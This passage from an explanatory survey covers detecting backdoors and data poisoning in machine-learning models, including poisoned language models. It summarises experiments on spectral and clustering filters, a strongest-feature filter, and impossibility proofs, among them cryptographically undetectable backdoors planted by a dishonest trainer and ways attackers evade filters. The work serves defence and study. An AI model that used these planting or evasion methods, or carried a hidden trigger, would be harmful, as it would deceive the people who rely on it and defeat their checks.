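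All these filters require the training data, but people often download a model whose weights they can inspect without having access to the data behind it. *ToxScreen* (2026) addresses this situation with a set of poisoned language models and tests whether defenders can recover the trigger. Spectral filtering cannot work there in its original form, because there are no training examples to score or delete.

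### Chest X-rays

The method needs fewer changes for medical imaging, where the task is often still image classification. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small training images of chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia, and on CIFAR-10 for comparison. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square on mislabelled images. Each setting had five training runs.

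The study ranks each image's outlier score within its class and measures the result by *AUROC*, the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second-last column gives the highest possible AUROC, which would occur if every poisoned image outranked every clean image in its class. This figure is a calculation, not a result from the study.

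| Dataset | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible | Caught by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| | 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| | 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| | 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| | 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.0% |

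The highest possible value is below 1 because the most unusual images in a clean class also get top ranks. At 5% poison, for example, the 235 poisoned X-rays can at best fill the top 16.2% of their class, with an average rank of 0.919. They would outrank all 1,214 clean images in that class but, on average, only 91.9% of the 3,259 images in the other. The highest possible value is therefore (1,214 + 3,259 × 0.919)/4,473, or 0.941.

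The spectral ranking on X-rays was therefore almost perfect within the target class, even though AUROC fell as the poison increased. Tamang also tested a fused score that weights the spectral rank and the activation-clustering flag equally, and its AUROC on X-rays was at least 0.996. Most of this gain probably came from clustering, which identified the class that contained the poison.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the training set was poisoned, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The attacker had added 5,000 images to a class of 5,000, so half of the resulting class was poisoned. Activation clustering ignored any group larger than 35% of its class, and it flagged nothing in any of the five runs. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but a possible reason is that with an even split, the class average lies midway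 between the clean and poisoned averages. Both groups are then equally far from it, so squared distance doesn't separate them.

Clustering raised no false alarms on unpoisoned X-rays in any run. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two runs and none in the other three. Whether a user gets a false warning could therefore depend on the random seed used in training.

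Tamang also tried flagging an image only when both methods flagged it. This rule cannot catch more poison than either method alone. It can reduce false alarms, but it did not eliminate them on clean CIFAR-10. In one X-ray run, clustering caught all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while the combined rule caught only 145. The spectral method flagged only the top 10% of each class, which was 145 of the 1,449 images in the target class, so the combined rule could not have caught more even with a better ranking.

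## Can any method detect hidden triggers without assumptions?

No method can detect hidden triggers in general from the training data alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a planted trigger can be identical to an ordinary feature of the data, so every filter depends on some assumption about attacks or about clean data. The paper came from Mądry's group at MIT, five years after the spectral filter.

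### A hat can be a trigger

A trigger is a feature like any other. A network learns it, as it learns wings or whiskers, because it helps predict a label. An honest collector could also, by chance, assemble exactly the dataset that an attacker produces. A detector that receives only the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. To do better, it needs assumptions about how the data should look or how attackers behave.

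To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they put a hat on something else. But the network could have learned the same association without an attacker if its owner had collected cat pictures from a website where people put hats on their pets.

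Some triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely.

These examples illustrate the argument but don't prove it, and the pasted hats were only somewhat realistic. The argument is still sound, but it only rules out a test that works on every possible dataset, and a defender just needs one that works on their own. A faulty camera could in principle put the same grey pixel on 500 photos of aeroplanes that someone then labels as birds, but anyone who knows roughly how photographs and labels go wrong would suspect an attack.

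### What earlier defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues group earlier defences by their assumptions. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume latent separability, which adaptive attacks can violate. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which doesn't hold when the trigger is a hat.

Jin, Sun and Rinard's filter, Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify clean ones. This assumption is reasonable for an aeroplane labelled "bird", but less safe for label-consistent attacks, whose images still match their labels.

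Certified defences assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. One such method splits the data among separate models and combines their votes, so each poisoned image can change at most one vote. To guarantee that 250 poisoned images can't change a prediction, the owner would need more than 500 models, each trained on fewer than 100 of CIFAR-10's images. Models trained on so little data miss the rare features that good accuracy depends on.

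### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears", and its *support* as the set of training images that have it.

To define strength, they use the *margin*, the network's score for an image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on images that have the feature but were left out of training, when exactly k training images have it. The feature's strength at k is

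s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. A few pictures of a rare dog breed teach a network a lot about that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture containing grass teaches it almost nothing.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed gap, than any other feature with the same number of supporting images. This assumption links detection to the success of the attack. A network trained without the poisoned examples should rarely give the attacker's label to an image with the trigger, while one trained on all of them usually does, so the margin has to rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added.

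They measured this on CIFAR-10 by adding a small red square to 1% of all training images, then training 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in training, while the margin on clean images did not change.

### How the detection algorithm works

The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the algorithm looks for a group of images that strongly reinforce one another.

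1. Train many networks on random subsets of the suspect data, and record each network's margin on every image.
2. For each image z, fit a linear formula, called a *datamodel*, that predicts its margin from the training images in the subset. The formula gives every training image i a weight w_z(i), which estimates how much including i raises the margin on z.
3. Search for the group of p images with the greatest estimated strength. For each image z in the group, take the average weight of the group's members minus the average weight of all other images, then average the result over the group.
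4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120. Score each image by how often it appears in the resulting groups, counting an appearance in a group of size k as 1/k.
5. Delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new network.

Suppose each poisoned image raises the margin on other poisoned images by 0.02 on average, and each clean image lowers it by 0.001. The poisoned group then has an estimated strength of 0.021. A random group would have a strength near zero because its members affect one another no more than other images affect them.

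If the datamodels are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every rival by a large enough gap, the group with the greatest estimated strength is guaranteed to be exactly the set of poisoned images. This condition is demanding because the rivals include every other group of the same size, even the poisoned set with a single image swapped for a clean one. If 500 poisoned images all reinforce one another equally, that swap lowers the strength by only about 0.4%, and the datamodels have to be precise enough to detect the difference.

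The guarantee also requires finding the best group, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In practice, the algorithm starts with a random group and repeatedly makes the swap that helps most until no swap helps. The guarantee does not cover this shortcut, so evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

### How well it worked

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. They define the poison rate as a share of the whole training set, but the rates in the label-consistent experiments are probably shares of the target class, since 10% of the whole set would be every image in that class. The table shows attack success after filtering and retraining.

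| Attack | Poison rate | No filter | Spectral filter | ISPL | Strongest-feature filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, perturbed images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
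| | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new filter reduced attack success to below 4% in all eight experiments, but it was the best only in the last two rows. ISPL did slightly better in the first six, and the spectral filter did slightly better against both attacks with perturbed images. The new filter also gave the lowest ordinary accuracy of any method in every experiment. It reduced accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, while ISPL always reduced it by less than one.

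The comparison may be unfair to SPECTRE. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the attack with perturbed images at 5% still succeeded 46.8% of the time after SPECTRE had filtered the data. Hayase and colleagues, however, had used SPECTRE to remove all 250 such images. The two groups used different networks, and SPECTRE is sensitive to its settings.

The shortcut in the search loses a good deal of information. Khaddaj and colleagues first ranked images by how strongly the known poisoned group affected them, which, with suitable training subsets, gave an AUROC of at least 0.97 in every experiment. The actual search, which isn't given the group, produced scores with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96.

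The method also requires a lot of computation, since each experiment uses 100,000 networks. That took about a day on 16 graphics processors because each network needed only about 40 seconds. If each network needed an hour on one processor, the experiment would take more than 11 processor-years.

### Can an attacker stay below the strongest natural feature?

An attacker can make the trigger look weak by using more poison. In the second experiment, the networks trained on random halves of the data had learned the trigger completely, so one more poisoned image made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was essentially zero even though the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. The AUROC for the known poisoned group was 0.61, and it rose to 0.99 when Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half.

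The researchers could spot the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. They also deleted 20% of the data in that experiment, instead of 10%, because they knew more of it was poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes and train a new batch of networks for each.

Adding more poisoned images can help the attacker even before the network has fully learned the trigger. If an attack needs the margin to rise by 10, then 100 poisoned images must add 0.1 each on average, while 1,000 must add only 0.01 each. The trigger could then be weaker than a natural feature that appears in equally many images, such as a large set of near-identical photographs of one car. But corrupting more of the data makes the poison easier to find by inspection and usually by spectral filtering.

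Correctly labelled images that carry the trigger should also reduce the trigger's strength, because they push the margin on mislabelled images the other way. This would probably lower the attack's success rate, as in Adaptive-Blend. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test their filter against such attacks.

Making the trigger pattern fainter does not always make the attack less successful. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses simple classifiers mathematically and finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in training. Experiments with a larger ResNet showed the same tendency. An attacker whose pattern is stronger than that peak could weaken it and succeed more often. Below the peak, weakening the pattern to evade detection reduces attack success. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports a similar trade-off for a detector that checks inputs after training. Evading it required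 either a less successful attack or a larger trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker who has planted a barely visible pattern may prefer to use it even if a tennis ball would be a more effective trigger. Removing the images with tennis balls from the training data would leave the planted pattern in place.

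### How much does trusted data restore?

Defenders often know more than the dataset contains. They may have a few thousand images they trust, or records of who supplied each image in the dataset. Records are especially useful against the hat argument, because where the images came from can't be determined from the images alone. If one new contributor supplied every cat in a hat, the dataset's owner has good reason to check those images, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

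Trusted images help a defender who knows what to look for. Suppose 5% of the birds in the suspect data have some feature, and none of 200 trusted birds do. If the feature were equally common in clean data, the chance of all 200 trusted birds lacking it would be about 1 in 28,000. But a defender who checked a million such features would get about 35 false alarms. If only 0.5% of the suspect birds had the feature, its absence from the trusted set would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance 37% of the time.

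In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who receives the training set, knows the exact probability of every clean example, and only has to decide whether an attack took place. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. For CIFAR-10-sized images, an error rate of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. Collecting more trusted images would not help, because the defender already knows the exact distribution of clean data.

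Such a number arises even in a simple case. Suppose clean images are random noise, and the attacker draws images from a secret list containing 0.1% of all possible images. Each image looks like ordinary noise, so the attacker can be detected only if images start to repeat. There are so many possible images that this would take roughly 10³⁶⁹⁷ draws.

The theorem's main weakness as a guide to practice is that it requires the detector to handle every kind of clean data, including noise, but doesn't require the attacker's images to install a working backdoor. A real trigger has to be regular enough for a network to learn, which gives the defender something to look for. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific settings, and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attack or the data.

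In a more realistic example, the detector measures the data along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows this direction can shift the poisoned points and flip their labels without changing the measurements. With half of 150 points poisoned, the detector found nothing unusual, although the poison had changed the classifier's decisions. The spectral filter is harder to fool this way because it computes its direction from the data after the attack.

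Knowledge about the model can also be useful. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, within its framework, a backdoor attack exists exactly when the model has spare capacity to memorise a pattern unrelated to its real task. If the model can memorise k such patterns, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates that the attack is impossible without spare capacity. The networks studied in this field clearly have it, since they learned triggers with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The 2021 paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, filtering out the poison is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. A general filter would therefore be as hard to build as a general method of robust training.

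### A trainer who poisons nothing

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a much stronger impossibility result, but for a different attacker, one who trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a network that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly.

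Their first construction works on any classifier. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the network's answer. Without the key, finding even one input that the altered and original networks classify differently would mean forging a signature. A customer who can only query the network therefore can't detect the backdoor, but one who inspects its weights might notice the added component.

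The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that classifies an input x as

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. Detecting the regularity would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

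Spectral methods fail here because the regularity changes the spacing of values along the secret direction but not how widely they vary. The covariance looks normal, so no direction stands out.

The result is less alarming for an owner who filters data, because the company poisons no training examples for a filter to remove. An owner who trains the network with their own random numbers is not exposed to this attack. The proof covers only simple networks whose random features stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that withstands inspection can also survive further training.

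They suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would not meet their definition of undetectable, and they cite the spectral filter as the reason. The adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues weaken that reason. But those attacks evaded four known filters, and nobody has shown that poisoned data can evade every efficient test, which is far harder.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest protecting a customer who buys a finished network by making the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose, or by adding noise to inputs to mask small alterations. Noise helps only if the customer knows roughly how large the alterations are.

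### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task. The defender only has to recognise an input that activates the backdoor, not find the backdoor in advance.

They define this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then picks a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share η of all inputs (ε in the paper). The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

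Defence is possible because the trigger is assumed to be random. If the attacker could choose the trigger first, they could start with a function that already contained an exception and "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The original and altered functions would then look alike, much as the honest and malicious hats do.

Whether the defender can win depends on the *VC dimension*, d, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if η is much smaller than 1/d.

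The winning method uses the suspect function's outputs on a sample of ordinary inputs to predict what a function without the backdoor would output for the input being tested. The sample must be small enough that it usually contains no inputs affected by the backdoor. The defender repeats this with many samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs give the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning. If it affects one input in 10,000, the samples can contain only about 2,000 inputs, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the defender will do better than guessing.

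Christiano and colleagues show that defenders with limited computing time can still succeed whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. For example, with small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input ends up at an unusually deep branch. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general Boolean circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the exception.

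An owner cannot use these results to identify which training images to delete. The theorem applies to poisoned networks only if the backdoor changes the network's answers on very few ordinary inputs and the trigger is itself a random ordinary input. Attackers usually choose an artificial pattern instead. Large neural networks are also so flexible that the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

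The impossibility result for circuits does not rule out filtering either, because it assumes a defender who never sees how the attacker built the altered function. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the secret key used in the construction could easily recognise the trigger, and suggest that access to a model's training data and training process might help in a similar way. The owner of a poisoned dataset already has some of that information, since in most of these attacks the trigger, or a weaker version of it, is visible in the poisoned images.
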